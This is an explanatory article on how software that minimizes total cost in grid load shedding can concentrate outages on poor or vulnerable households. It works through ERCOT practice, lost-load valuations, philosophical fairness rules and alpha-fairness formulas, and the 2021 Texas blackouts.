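# Distributional harms when AI optimizes shared infrastructure for aggregate efficiency

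## How minimizing a total cost decides who loses power

Distributional harms come from how a burden is divided among people, whatever its total size. They can arise wherever software runs something that many people depend on, such as a power grid or a school bus network, by minimizing or maximizing a single sum, called an aggregate objective, such as total cost, total energy not delivered, or peak demand. Under such an objective, two plans with the same total are equally good, even if one spreads short outages across a city and the other leaves a single neighborhood without power all day.

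A power cut harms some households more than others. Low-income households have little money for a generator, a hotel room or replacement food. Medically dependent households include someone who needs powered equipment, such as an oxygen concentrator, or a heated or cooled room to stay well. Other households have little flexibility. They cannot use less electricity, or use it at a different time, without serious harm, perhaps because the home is badly insulated or someone works fixed shifts. A household can belong to all three groups.

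The mechanism is easy to see in electricity because a shortage forces somebody to go without power within minutes. Most cases documented so far involve fixed rules or conventional optimization programs rather than learned AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to any learned system that minimizes a total cost.

### From a shortage to a list of feeders

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators must match customers' consumption second by second. In North America, the grid's frequency holds steady at 60 hertz when the two are balanced. When consumption exceeds production, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, power plants disconnect to protect their machinery, which deepens the shortage and can bring down the whole system. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of that state's grid, warns in *Using Load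 Shed to Address Shortages in the Generation Supply* (2024) that recovery from such a collapse could take many days or weeks.

ERCOT holds spare generation in reserve to avoid reaching that point, and it acts in stages as the reserve shrinks. ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026) gives the thresholds. The first alert begins when reserves drop below 2,500 megawatts (MW) and ERCOT does not expect them to recover within 30 minutes. It then brings on any remaining generators and imports power from neighboring grids. Below 2,000 MW, it asks the public to conserve and calls on large industrial customers that are paid to cut back. Below 1,500 MW, or if the frequency falls below 59.8 hertz for any length of time, it orders load shedding, which means deliberately cutting some customers' power so that supply matches demand and the grid does not collapse. ERCOT has done this four times,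 starting with 500 MW in December 1989. The largest order, in February 2021, was for 20,000 MW. One megawatt serves about 250 Texas homes at peak hours.

ERCOT's order specifies only how many megawatts to cut. Each of 20 transmission operators must cut a share equal to its share of the previous year's peak demand, and the utilities then choose which customers lose power. ERCOT does not oversee those local plans. In a shortage, utilities usually switch off whole feeders (also called circuits), the local power lines that each serve a group of customers, although many utilities can also disconnect single homes through smart meters. A household therefore usually keeps or loses power together with everyone else on its line.

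Utilities try to rotate outages among groups of feeders, restoring power to one group and then cutting it to another. According to ERCOT, smaller operators aim to rotate outages every 10 to 30 minutes, and larger operators every hour or more. Hospitals, nursing homes, police and fire stations, water plants and critical gas facilities generally get priority if they have registered with their utility, but they can also lose power in a deep or long shortage.

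### Fixed rules, solvers and learned models

Software can choose which feeders to disconnect to shed the required megawatts in different ways. One is to follow a fixed rule, written in advance, that goes through the feeders in order, skips the protected ones, and restores each after a set time. In *Texas Electric Grid*, CoServ, an electric cooperative in north Texas, describes a rule that rotates feeders in time blocks and gives designated critical loads priority for restoration as far as practicable. Rules like this are still the usual way to carry out a load-shedding order.

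An optimization solver takes an explicit objective and a set of limits, and computes the plan that best meets the objective within those limits. Grid operators use solvers around the clock to decide which power plants should run, and at what output, to minimize total cost. Researchers have applied the same mathematics to deciding whose power to cut.

Learned models differ from both because their behavior comes from patterns in data. Grid operators use them mainly for prediction. Tongxin Zheng of New England's grid operator calls demand forecasting their most successful application in grid operations (Zheng, in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*). *AI in Power Systems*, from the Australian operator AEMO, reports that when six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States exchanged information in September 2024, most of them were exploring learned models for operational forecasting.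 ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) also describes decision-support tools that would give control-room staff real-time recommendations.

Utilities use learned models for other work, including facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). They also use them to rank maintenance jobs, according to Wilden (2026), *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, which cites an expert who doubts that most utilities could trace what went into an AI system, what it did and why. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission took up a requirement that utilities report on their AI use twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The regulators said they were worried about new risk to critical infrastructure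 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

None of these applications chooses which customers to disconnect, but they can indirectly affect who loses power. A demand forecast influences how much reserve an operator holds, and a maintenance ranking influences whose line fails next. Models that do choose which load to cut exist in simulation. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (Zhou, Severino and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses a neural network to speed up a solver that would otherwise be too slow for an emergency.

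### The cost-minimizing solution

To write the choice as an optimization problem, number the feeders and let xᵢ be the energy that the utility withholds from feeder i, in megawatt-hours (MWh). Let vᵢ be the value of lost load there, the money value that planners assign to a unit of electricity that customers want and do not get. The solver must then

> minimize Σᵢ vᵢ xᵢ
>
> subject to: energy delivered ≤ energy available; 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ the demand of feeder i; and the flow on every line ≤ that line's limit.

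In a simple example, a utility supplies three feeders, A, B and C. Each needs 10 MW, which at the Texas ratio is about 2,500 homes. Supply falls to 20 MW for four hours, so the utility must withhold 10 MW throughout, or 40 MWh in total. Planners value lost load at $20,000 per MWh on A, $7,000 on B and $3,000 on C. The example ignores line limits for now.

The solver cuts C entirely, at a cost of 40 × $3,000 = $120,000. Putting the whole cut on B would cost $280,000, and on A $800,000. Splitting the cut would also cost more than cutting only C. While C still has power, moving one megawatt-hour of loss from B to C saves $4,000, and moving one from A to C saves more. In a deeper shortage of 15 MW, C would lose all its power, B would lose half and A would lose none.

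Next month's shortage has the same numbers, so the optimizer cuts power to C again. After ten such events, C has spent 40 hours without power and the other two feeders have spent none. Solving all ten events as one problem would not change this, because the objective is a plain sum in which C's fortieth hour without power adds as much as its first. To spread the cuts, someone has to add a term to the objective, or a limit, that depends on how much each feeder has already lost.

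If planners instead value every megawatt-hour at $10,000, wherever the customer lives, every possible division of the 40 MWh costs $400,000. The objective then no longer favors cutting C, but it doesn't favor sharing the cut either. Which of the tied solutions the solver returns depends on the details of its procedure, and the same program with the same inputs will normally return the same one again, so equal values alone don't make the outages rotate.

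Research papers often value every unit of lost load equally. The minimum load shedding problem in *Fairly Extreme* (2023) minimizes the total load cut, given what a damaged network can still generate and carry. Zhou and colleagues also include the cost of running the generators, but weight the cuts so heavily that avoiding them comes first.

Letting a solver choose who loses power can lower the total cost. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) compared an optimized schedule with a round-robin, in which each zone takes a one-hour turn, using the same demand data for both. The round-robin cost 465,640 units and the optimized schedule 360,210, about 23 percent less. (The paper reports 29 percent because it divides the difference by the optimized cost.) A manager who looked only at these totals would have good reason to drop the round-robin, even though it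 gave all zones an equal number of outages.

### What an undelivered megawatt-hour is worth

The result in the example depends on three dollar figures. No market sets them, because customers do not normally buy protection from outages by the hour. Economists can estimate the value of lost load by studying what people spend on backup power, dividing economic output by electricity use, collecting the costs of actual outages, or running surveys about hypothetical ones. The Brattle Group, a consultancy, ran a survey for ERCOT in spring 2024 and published the results in *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024).

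Brattle described outages of various lengths to its respondents. Businesses estimated what each outage would cost them. Households were asked whether they would pay a one-time fee to a company that could supply backup power for that outage, and some then saw a second price, higher or lower depending on their answer. A statistical model of choice was used to estimate the average household's willingness to pay from these yes-or-no answers. Brattle then divided the value of avoiding an outage by the energy an average customer would have used in that time.

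| Customers | Value of avoiding a one-hour outage | Average use | Value per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | $7 | 1.8 kW | $3,964 |
| Small businesses | $1,268 | 1.9 kW | $666,907 |
| Medium and large businesses | $7,413 | 326.3 kW | $22,721 |

The small-business figure is so high because it divides a shop's loss, over a thousand dollars in an hour without power, by about as much electricity as a house uses. The regional average, weighted by each class's share of consumption, was $35,685 per MWh, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly $25,000 to $53,000. Small businesses account for more than half of that average, though they use only 3 percent of the electricity.

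Texas uses these numbers for planning. Brattle's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability* reports that ERCOT recommended a single figure of about $35,000 and that the state's utility commission adopted the estimates for its market design work. ERCOT bases the shares in its load-shedding orders on past peak demand, not the value of lost load. The three-feeder result therefore describes what would happen if a utility gave a solver a separate value for each feeder, not how Texas utilities currently choose which feeders to cut.

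If a utility used willingness to pay to rank who loses power, income would affect the ranking. Brattle's model calculates willingness to pay by dividing the benefit of avoiding the outage by how strongly the household reacts to price. Suppose two families would suffer equally from the same four hours without heating, but giving up a dollar matters twice as much to the poorer one. The poorer family's willingness to pay would be half as large, although its need is the same. Brattle's review of earlier studies notes that low values may reflect a lower ability to pay.

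Households with a health need for power said they would pay more than others to avoid short outages, but the two groups' answers converge for longer ones, even though the danger to someone on battery-backed equipment grows as the hours pass. A limit on what people can afford would produce this pattern, but the survey cannot establish that as the cause.

By these figures, long outages for a few homes also cost less than short ones for many. An average household would pay about $7 to avoid one hour without power and about $14 to avoid four. Cutting power to four homes for an hour each therefore costs $28, while cutting it to one home for four hours costs $14. The three-feeder example assumed a constant value per megawatt-hour. With survey values like these, a solver could lower the total cost by concentrating outages, even among identical homes.

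The household numbers come from a survey that Brattle sent only by email, and 3.4 percent of the households it contacted completed it. Reweighting the answers by income, electricity use and other traits changed the value for a one-hour outage only from $7.08 to $7.03, which is reassuring about those traits. But the census does not record who needs electricity for health reasons, so Brattle took that share from its own respondents. The survey also missed anyone without internet access. Brattle warns that what people say they would buy may not match what they do, and that its values for one-day and three-day outages are too uncertain to use directly in resilience planning.

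### Four routes to unequal burdens

**Values that track income.** By Brattle's figures, a feeder serving shops and offices ranks far above a residential one in priority for keeping power, and a prosperous residential feeder would probably rank above a poor one. The more finely a utility measures the value of lost load, the more closely its order of cuts will follow income and commercial activity. Using a single value for all customers removes this source of unequal treatment but not the others.

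**Exemptions for feeders with critical sites.** A utility that spares a hospital normally spares every home on the hospital's feeder, so homes on the other feeders have longer outages. Suppose a utility has 100 feeders of 10 MW each and must cut 200 MW for ten hours. If all 100 take turns, each is dark for two hours. If the utility exempts 50 of them, each of the others is dark for four. If the required cut rises to 500 MW, those other 50 are all dark the whole time, because no feeders are left to take a turn. A fixed rule with a list of exemptions has the same effect as an optimizer here. Whether poor households are worse off depends on where the critical sites are.

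Medically dependent households do not automatically benefit from lists of critical loads. Section 38.076 of the Texas Utilities Code directs the utility commission to define which types of critical load may get the highest priority for restoration. CoServ's list covers only nonresidential members, so a home with a ventilator benefits mainly if it shares a feeder with a listed site. ERCOT advises people with critical medical needs to register with their utility and have their own backup plan.

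**Network position.** Electricity flows over the available lines according to physical law, and each line can carry only so much before it overheats. If damage limits the line to A to 5 MW in the three-feeder example, A must lose half its supply, however highly planners value it. C loses the other 5 MW, and the total cost rises from $120,000 to $460,000. Location matters even when every megawatt-hour has equal value, because cutting load in one place may relieve an overloaded line more effectively than cutting it elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues expect cost-minimizing cuts to show more bias between places when the purpose is to relieve local congestion.

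*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) simulated the sudden loss of a generator and found that particular buses (points in a grid model where lines, generators or customers connect) were at much higher risk when the objective had no term for equity. Spreading the cuts more evenly could raise the total slightly. Where customers connect to the grid can also protect them from cuts. Some large industrial customers connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system, so they are not on a feeder. Brattle found that these customers make up about a tenth of large business customers in the ERCOT region but use 58 percent of the electricity that large business customers consume, and that utilities generally do not cut them even in long and deep shortages.

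Grid operators would rather persuade customers to use less power than disconnect them, so they use payments, higher prices at peak hours or devices that adjust themselves. If the objective is only to lower the total peak, every kilowatt saved counts the same, and the reductions come from whoever can make them most cheaply. Large industrial customers in Texas earn money this way. A family that cannot turn down its heating pays the high price or goes cold, and the objective counts neither outcome. Differences in equipment widen the gap. Brattle's review cites evidence that households in lower-income areas are less likely to adopt technologies such as batteries, which can power a home through an outage.

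Warning people in advance helps only those who can act on it. In Brattle's survey, 20 percent of households said no amount of warning would substantially reduce the cost and inconvenience of an outage, and another 38 percent said they would need at least a full day. ERCOT, however, bases its first emergency alert on the likely level of reserves over the next 30 minutes.

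## What a fair share of a shortage could mean

A program that minimizes total cost applies a utilitarian theory of morality, whether or not its designers had one in mind. Utilitarians hold that the right choice is the one with the greatest total benefit, whoever receives it. Many philosophers disagree. Some give extra weight to people who are badly off, some care mainly that everybody has enough, and others ask whether people with equal claims were treated equally. Engineers can turn each of these positions into a formula, and the formulas produce very different allocations for the same shortage.

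In the three-feeder example, the utility has 80 MWh for feeders that need 40 MWh each, and planners value a megawatt-hour at $20,000 on A, $7,000 on B and $3,000 on C. The cheapest plan leaves C dark and costs $120,000. Equal shares would give each feeder two thirds of the power it needs and cost $400,000.

### The case for the smallest total

That extra $280,000 is the best argument for the cheapest plan. If the dollar figures reflect real harm, such as spoiled medicine, closed clinics and lost wages, equal sharing does more than three times as much damage. Anyone who recommends equal sharing has to explain to the people on A why they should suffer much greater harm to spare the people on C a much smaller one.

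Economists add that the winners could pay the losers, an idea that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks put in its standard form in 1939. In Kaldor's version, a change counts as an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. Suppose the utility switches from equal shares to cutting only C. Customers on A gain about $267,000 and those on B about $93,000, while those on C lose a further $80,000. Customers on A and B could pay those on C that $80,000, or $32 for each of C's 2,500 homes, and together still be about $280,000 better off. If they actually paid, and the money covered the loss, it is hard to see what C's residents could complain about.

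But the test requires only that the winners be able to pay. Kaldor regarded actual payment as a political question, and a household that loses power in rotating load shedding normally gets nothing. In *Fairly Wired*, Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi (2025) mention one design that would compensate points on the grid in real time for the load they give up, but they note that it needs advanced communications equipment and that developing countries need something simpler.

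The right sum is also hard to find. Brattle's survey measured what households would pay to avoid an outage, but compensation should match what they would accept for enduring one. Income limits only the first amount, so payments based on the survey would probably shortchange poor households. The $32 figure is also an average, which can hide severe losses. Four hours without power in mild weather does little harm to most households, but a person whose oxygen concentrator stops may die, and no later payment can undo that. The compensation argument therefore works best for short outages with ordinary losses.

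Utilitarians can accept part of this criticism, because their theory is about welfare and a dollar buys more welfare for a poor household than for a rich one. The usual correction is to multiply each feeder's losses by a distributional weight, wᵢ, that is larger where people have less money:

> minimize Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ xᵢ

Suppose a dollar matters three times as much to households on feeder C as to those on the other feeders. A megawatt-hour on C then counts as $9,000, more than B's $7,000, so the solver blacks out B. The weights move the outage to another neighborhood but don't spread it, because the objective is still a plain sum of weighted losses.

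### Priority, equality and levelling down

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) examines reasons to accept a smaller total benefit for a better distribution. He starts with an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagined having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to a suburb would benefit the healthy child substantially more than moving to a city, where the other child could get special treatment, would benefit that child. A utilitarian would choose the suburb. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the child who was worse off, though other considerations might outweigh that urgency.

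One possible reason is that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit contrasted this with the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." On this view, comparisons between people are irrelevant. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

The Priority View goes further than the distributional weights above, which correct for a dollar doing more good in a poor home. Parfit gives more weight to benefits that go to worse-off people even when the benefits are equal in size, and he says that how much more is a matter of judgment. In a load-shedding program, the natural way to express this view is to count each further hour without power more than the last. Unlike fixed weights, this makes the solver spread the cuts.

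Equality and priority have different implications when nobody can help the people who are worst off. Suppose a storm brings down the line to C. No plan can restore C that day, and the available 80 MWh are exactly enough for A and B. If inequality is bad in itself, switching off A and B as well would make things better in one respect, although it would help nobody. Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians usually value other things too, so they need not recommend the blackout, and some answer that levelling down always makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejected that defense, because a moral theory must also be right about what makes an outcome better in any respect.

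In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin replies that the objection depends on the assumption that nothing can be better or worse unless it is better or worse for someone. Temkin thinks other widely held ideals, such as people getting what they deserve, also conflict with that assumption. Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by holding that inequality is wrong only when it results from unjust treatment. A storm is not unjust treatment, so on this view there is no reason to darken A and B.

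For software this is a practical matter, because designers often enforce equality by capping an inequality measure. The most familiar measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one party has everything. If feeder i receives a share sᵢ of its demand, n is the number of feeders and s̄ is the average share, then

> G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n²s̄)

The cheapest plan gives A, B and C shares of 1, 1 and 0, for a Gini coefficient of 0.33. When the coefficient is capped at 0.2, the solver leaves A at full power and gives B 60 percent and C 40 percent. This plan costs $184,000, which is $64,000 more than the cheapest one.

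When the line to C is down, the only way to satisfy the same cap is to switch everyone off. Cutting A and B by the same percentage leaves the coefficient at 0.33, because it depends only on proportions, and cutting them by different percentages raises it. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 model by Fang that measures the percentage of load each customer group loses instead of what it receives. A cap of 0.2 on that measure would force A and B to give up about 44 percent of their power each, again with no gain to C. An egalitarian philosopher can weigh equality against other values, but a hard constraint overrides everything in the objective. A simulation of wildfire shutoffs in California, covered later, produced a case of levelling down.

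Giving priority to the worse off also requires deciding who they are. Parfit distinguishes people whose lives as a whole go worse, people who are worse off now, and people with more urgent needs. He tests the distinction with a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. The same question arises in a power cut, when a wealthy person on a ventilator has the most urgent need on the street but a healthy family behind on its rent may have the worse life overall. Income-based weights help only the family, and a medical register helps only the ventilator user.

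### Claims, turns and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome bases his theory of fairness on claims. A person has a claim to a good when others owe it to that person in particular; it is not enough that having it would be good for them. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argued that utilitarianism cannot adequately explain when fairness requires choosing at random. In Broome's theory, as Piller describes it in *Treating Broome Fairly*, claims ought to be satisfied, and in proportion to their strength, but only the requirement of proportion concerns fairness.

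If three households have equal claims and none of them gets any power, Broome therefore counts the result as perfectly fair, even though the available electricity is wasted. He treats fairness as one good among several, so the benefit of supplying some households can outweigh fairness.

When a good cannot be divided, a lottery at least gives people equal chances of getting it. This is second best, since one person still gets the good and another does not. In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders discusses a lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, England, which caused a public outcry. He prefers lotteries to auctions among people with equal claims because lotteries exclude unjust influences. Ranking electricity feeders by customers' willingness to pay resembles an auction in that money influences who keeps power.

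Electricity is easier to share than a school place, because feeders can take turns. If A, B and C are each dark for 80 minutes of the four hours, everyone gets two thirds of their power and no lottery is needed. But if the shortage ends after one hour, only the first feeder in the rotation will have lost power. A utility that always starts with C will therefore cut C's power more over the years, even though its schedule gives each feeder equal time. It would be fairer to draw the order at random or to start each rotation where the last one stopped.

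Claims can also differ in strength. If C's claim is twice as strong as A's or B's, perhaps because many of its residents depend on medical equipment, proportional satisfaction gives C all its 40 MWh and the others 20 MWh each. Deciding what would make the claim exactly twice as strong is much harder than calculating these shares.

Fairness can also conflict with helping the most people, a problem that Broome (1994) discusses for the rationing of medical care in *Fairness versus doing the most good*. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing it. By that reasoning, a utility that can keep only one of two lines running should choose the line with five ventilator users over the line with one. Unlike a plain sum, Broome's theory can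 still account for the less than fair treatment of the person on the other line.

### Enough for everyone

Another position replaces comparisons between people with a threshold. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that morality requires each person to have enough, and that equality beyond that point has no moral importance of its own. According to Powers and Faden, in *Inequalities in Health, Inequalities in Health Care*, Norman Daniels defended a related idea, that everyone is entitled to a decent minimum of health care, partly because good health is so important for carrying out most life plans. Electricity is similarly important in a home where someone's health depends on it.

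With a guaranteed minimum, the solver still minimizes total cost, but every feeder must receive at least a set share of its demand. If that share is a quarter, C receives 10 MWh, which the solver takes from B, and the total cost rises from $120,000 to $160,000. A guarantee of one half raises the total to $200,000. The supply can support a guarantee of at most two thirds, which produces the equal-shares plan.

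So a modest guarantee reduces overall efficiency only slightly, but whether it is enough depends on the home. One hour of power in four may recharge phones and a medical battery but still leave a badly insulated house dangerously cold in a hard freeze. The guarantee also doesn't limit inequality above the threshold.

The position faces a problem when there is too little for everyone to have enough. Suppose homes need power for three of the four hours to stay safely warm. Equal sharing gives every feeder two hours and 40 minutes, so all three fall short. The same 80 MWh could give A and B three hours each and leave C with two. If the aim is to get as many people as possible over the threshold, the second plan is better, even though it leaves C colder than equal sharing would. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would object, but that objection might be wrong if two hours and 40 minutes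 of power is no safer than two hours.

### From the plain sum to the worst-off feeder

One family of formulas, called alpha-fairness, covers much of the ground between utilitarianism and strict priority for the worst-off. Let uᵢ be the value of the service that feeder i receives, here its megawatt-hours multiplied by their dollar value. The solver must then

> maximize Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α)

When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of uᵢ replaces it. Virtamo lists the main cases in *Fairness*, a set of lecture notes on communication networks. Setting α to 0 gives the plain sum, setting it to 1 gives what engineers call proportional fairness, and letting it grow without limit gives the max-min rule, under which the worst-off party does as well as possible.

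An extra megawatt-hour for feeder i raises the objective by vᵢ / uᵢ^α. At α = 0 this is its dollar value, so C gets nothing. As α rises, the solver discounts that value more heavily for feeders that already have a lot. At α = ½, A keeps all its power, B gets 70 percent and C gets 30 percent. At α = 1 the dollar values cancel, and each feeder gets two thirds.

Proportional fairness can also be defined by percentage changes. An allocation is proportionally fair if no alternative makes the percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero. Moving from two thirds each to the cheapest plan would give A and B 50 percent more power and C 100 percent less, which adds up to exactly zero. The units don't matter for percentages, so planners' disagreements about the value of lost load don't affect the result. (Despite the similar name, this differs from Broome's rule of satisfying claims in proportion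 to their strength.)

Above α = 1 the order reverses and C does best. At the limit, the max-min rule gives C all its power, which makes C's service worth $120,000, the most it can be. Any plan that does this and gives A and B at least $120,000 worth of service each satisfies the rule, so the rule doesn't determine how to divide the rest between them.

Leximin fills that gap by applying the same rule to the worst-off party, then to the next worst-off, and so on. In the example, it raises A and B together until each has service worth about $207,000, which requires meeting 74 percent of B's demand but only 26 percent of A's.

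*Fairly Wired* applies leximin to the time households spend connected. It includes a small network that shows why leximin does not level down. Three households need 2 units of power each, and the supply is 4. The wire to household 2 runs through household 1, while household 3 has its own wire. Households 2 and 3 cannot both have power at once, because household 1 would also have to be on and the three would need 6 units, so each gets half the time. Household 1 can stay on throughout without taking anything from them. Leximin therefore gives it full service, whereas a rule requiring equal hours would turn it off half the time without helping anyone.

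These allocations can be hard to find. The researchers assume that a household gets no use from power unless its full demand is met. They prove that even deciding whether every household can have power half the time is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly. The problem includes, as a special case, splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For networks that branch without loops, their algorithm comes as close to leximin as the user wants. It repeatedly solves weighted-sum problems, the kind a utilitarian planner would solve, but the resulting allocation can be far from utilitarian.

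The rules produce these plans for the three feeders. The last column gives the share of the best achievable value that each plan loses.

| Rule | A served | B served | C served | Cost of lost power | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total cost (α = 0) | 100% | 100% | 0% | $120,000 | 0% |
| Guaranteed minimum of 25% | 100% | 75% | 25% | $160,000 | 4% |
| α = ½ | 100% | 70% | 30% | $168,000 | 4% |
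| Gini cap of 0.2 on shares served | 100% | 60% | 40% | $184,000 | 6% |
| Max-min rule on dollar losses | 90% | 73% | 37% | $228,000 | 10% |
| Distributional weight of 3 for C | 100% | 0% | 100% | $280,000 | 15% |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 67% | 67% | 67% | $400,000 | 26% |
| α = 2 | 38% | 64% | 98% | $599,000 | 44% |
| Leximin on dollar value of service | 26% | 74% | 100% | $665,000 | 50% |

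### Equal in what?

Leximin cuts A's power the most because each megawatt-hour is worth so much there. A few megawatt-hours give A service worth more than all that C could receive, so the formula counts A as well off. That may be acceptable if A is a street of expensive shops. But if planners value A's power highly because it has a dialysis clinic, the largest cut falls on the people with the greatest need.

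Applying the max-min rule to losses instead of service reverses the result. The rule then makes the largest dollar loss as small as possible, which happens when each feeder loses about $76,000. A keeps 90 percent of its power and C keeps 37 percent, whereas C gets all of its power when the same rule is applied to service with the same dollar values. If the rule applies to the share of demand served, every feeder gets two thirds. The choice of what to equalize therefore matters as much as the choice of rule, and a paper that reports only that its algorithm is "max-min fair" leaves out what the algorithm equalizes.

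Inequality scores have the same weakness. The cheapest plan has a Gini coefficient of 0.33 for the power that feeders receive and 0.67 for the power they lose. Total hours without power can also mislead. Two 40-minute cuts add up to the same time as one 80-minute cut, but someone whose equipment runs for an hour on its battery can get through only the shorter cuts, provided the battery has time to recharge between them.

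The most important complication is that people differ in need. Mao and colleagues, who model repairs and power supply after a disaster, distinguish horizontal fairness, which means similar service for all affected places, from vertical fairness, which protects people more if the same outage would harm them more. Their horizontal model applies alpha-fairness to the average share of demand served at each bus (a node in the power network). For vertical fairness, they multiply each bus's shortfall by its score on the Social Vulnerability Index, which rates how well a community can cope with a disaster, and minimize the largest weighted shortfall. Each bus must also keep a set fraction of what it would get under the horizontal plan, and planners can limit the extra cost.

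Suppose feeders A, B and C have vulnerability scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Under the horizontal plan, each gets two thirds of its power. If every feeder must keep at least three quarters of that share, none can fall below half of its power. The vertical rule then gives A 50 percent, B 67 percent and C 83 percent. Without the protected minimum, A would drop to 43 percent. The minimum limits how much power other areas can lose to protect vulnerable ones.

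Horizontal and vertical fairness don't always conflict. When Mao and colleagues tested their models on a standard 33-bus network with illustrative vulnerability scores, some plans achieved the best possible result on both, at a lower cost than the horizontal plan they started from. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small simulated network. A more basic limitation is that the index scores whole communities, so a ventilator user in a prosperous district gets the same low score as the neighbors. A plan that is vertically fair between areas can therefore still fail the household with the most to lose.

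### The price of fairness

Equal sharing more than triples the cost of lost power in the example. It also lowers the value of the power delivered from $1,080,000 to $800,000, a drop of 26 percent. Both figures describe the same plan, so an advocate can cite whichever suits the argument. Researchers call the 26 percent the price of fairness, the share of the best achievable total value that a fairness rule gives up.

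Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced the measure in *The Price of Fairness* (2011) and asked how large it could get. They assumed n parties who would each reach the same maximum value if they had the resource to themselves, and proved these upper limits:

> Proportional fairness: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n
>
> Max-min fairness: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

For two parties, the limits are 8.6 and 11.1 percent, so fairness never sacrifices much efficiency. For 100 parties, they are 81 and 96 percent. These are worst cases, and most real problems should fall well below them, but the theorem does not guarantee a small loss for a utility with hundreds of feeders.

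*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) makes these results more precise. With two parties, proportional fairness reduces the total benefit by at most 6.7 percent. The original formula for the largest possible loss under proportional fairness is exact only when the number of parties is a square number, while the max-min formula is exact for any number. The paper also covers parties with unequal maximum benefits, and finds that the largest possible loss grows as those maximums move further apart. The loss can be greatest when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little.

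That explains why the example exceeds the original limits, which for three parties are 18 and 25 percent. Full service is worth $800,000 on A and only $120,000 on C. Real valuations can differ even more. Brattle's figure for small businesses is about 170 times its figure for homes, so treating both alike would look very expensive in dollars. If planners counted full service to any feeder as worth the same, every way of using the 80 MWh would have the same total value, and the price of fairness would be zero. A high price of fairness may therefore come more from how planners valued people's electricity than from any real waste.

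The loss in total value can still be a good reason to stop short of the strictest rule. Going from proportional fairness to leximin on dollar value gives C another $40,000 worth of power and B another $21,000, but takes $326,000 worth from A. Even someone who cares strongly about the worst-off might refuse that trade. However, Mao and colleagues found that in their simulated network, a strong emphasis on equal service sometimes reduced efficiency less than an intermediate one did. They attribute this partly to differences in demand between buses, because they measured fairness by the share of demand served and efficiency by the amount served.

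### Who gets counted and who decides

Every formula so far takes as given a list of people, a measure of harm and a key number. Scholars of energy justice, a field that studies the ethics of how societies produce and share energy, also ask where those came from. They commonly divide the subject into distributive justice (who gets the benefits and burdens), recognition justice (whose needs a system ignores or misunderstands) and procedural justice (how people make the decisions). Critics find the framework vague and hard to turn into policy, but it does identify problems that a better objective cannot fix.

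Recognition affects which needs appear in the data. The census does not record medical need for electricity, so a program that relies on it cannot single out medically dependent households for protection, whatever its value of alpha. A critical-load list that omits homes, like CoServ's, cannot identify these households either.

Procedure matters because the theories leave many choices unsettled. Parfit offers no figure for how much priority the worst-off should get, and the mathematics doesn't make an alpha of 1 more just than an alpha of 2. Somebody has to choose the number, along with the size of any guaranteed minimum and what to equalize. People who would lose power under the plan may know things planners don't, such as how long their batteries last or which building has no working stairs.

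## The Texas blackouts of February 2021

Winter Storm Uri led to the largest deliberate power cuts in US history, most of them in Texas. Local utilities carried them out using fixed rules in written load-shedding plans, without an optimizer or a learned model. The outages are hard to interpret because ice and cold were cutting off customers at the same time.

### How an order for megawatts became days without power

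Frozen equipment and a shortage of gas shut down power plants across the state on the night of February 14. ERCOT declared its first alert at 12:15 a.m. and ordered load shedding at 1:20 a.m., according to a timeline by the Houston news site Click2Houston (2022). The frequency still fell to 59.302 hertz at 1:55 a.m. before it stopped falling, 0.002 hertz above the level at which relays begin switching off feeders automatically. Texas rules set that level and also let power plants disconnect themselves after nine minutes below 59.4 hertz, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards.

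ERCOT then kept power cuts in place for more than 70 hours. For over two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, nearly half the Texas grid's record winter demand. During the previous big freeze, in February 2011, power cuts in ERCOT's area had lasted less than seven and a half hours.

The utilities could not choose freely which feeders to switch off. Their plans exempted feeders with hospitals and other critical customers. The Texas definition of critical customers also includes people with life-sustaining equipment at home, but sparing a single home is hard because utilities switch off whole feeders. Utilities also had to reserve feeders carrying at least a quarter of demand for the automatic relays, because the relays cannot help stop a collapse by cutting feeders that have already been switched off.

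At the worst point, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut about 28 percent of demand. If a utility's critical customers were on feeders carrying another quarter of its demand, only half would remain for rotation. Taking the full cut from that half would leave each of its feeders dark about 56 percent of the time, even with perfect rotation.

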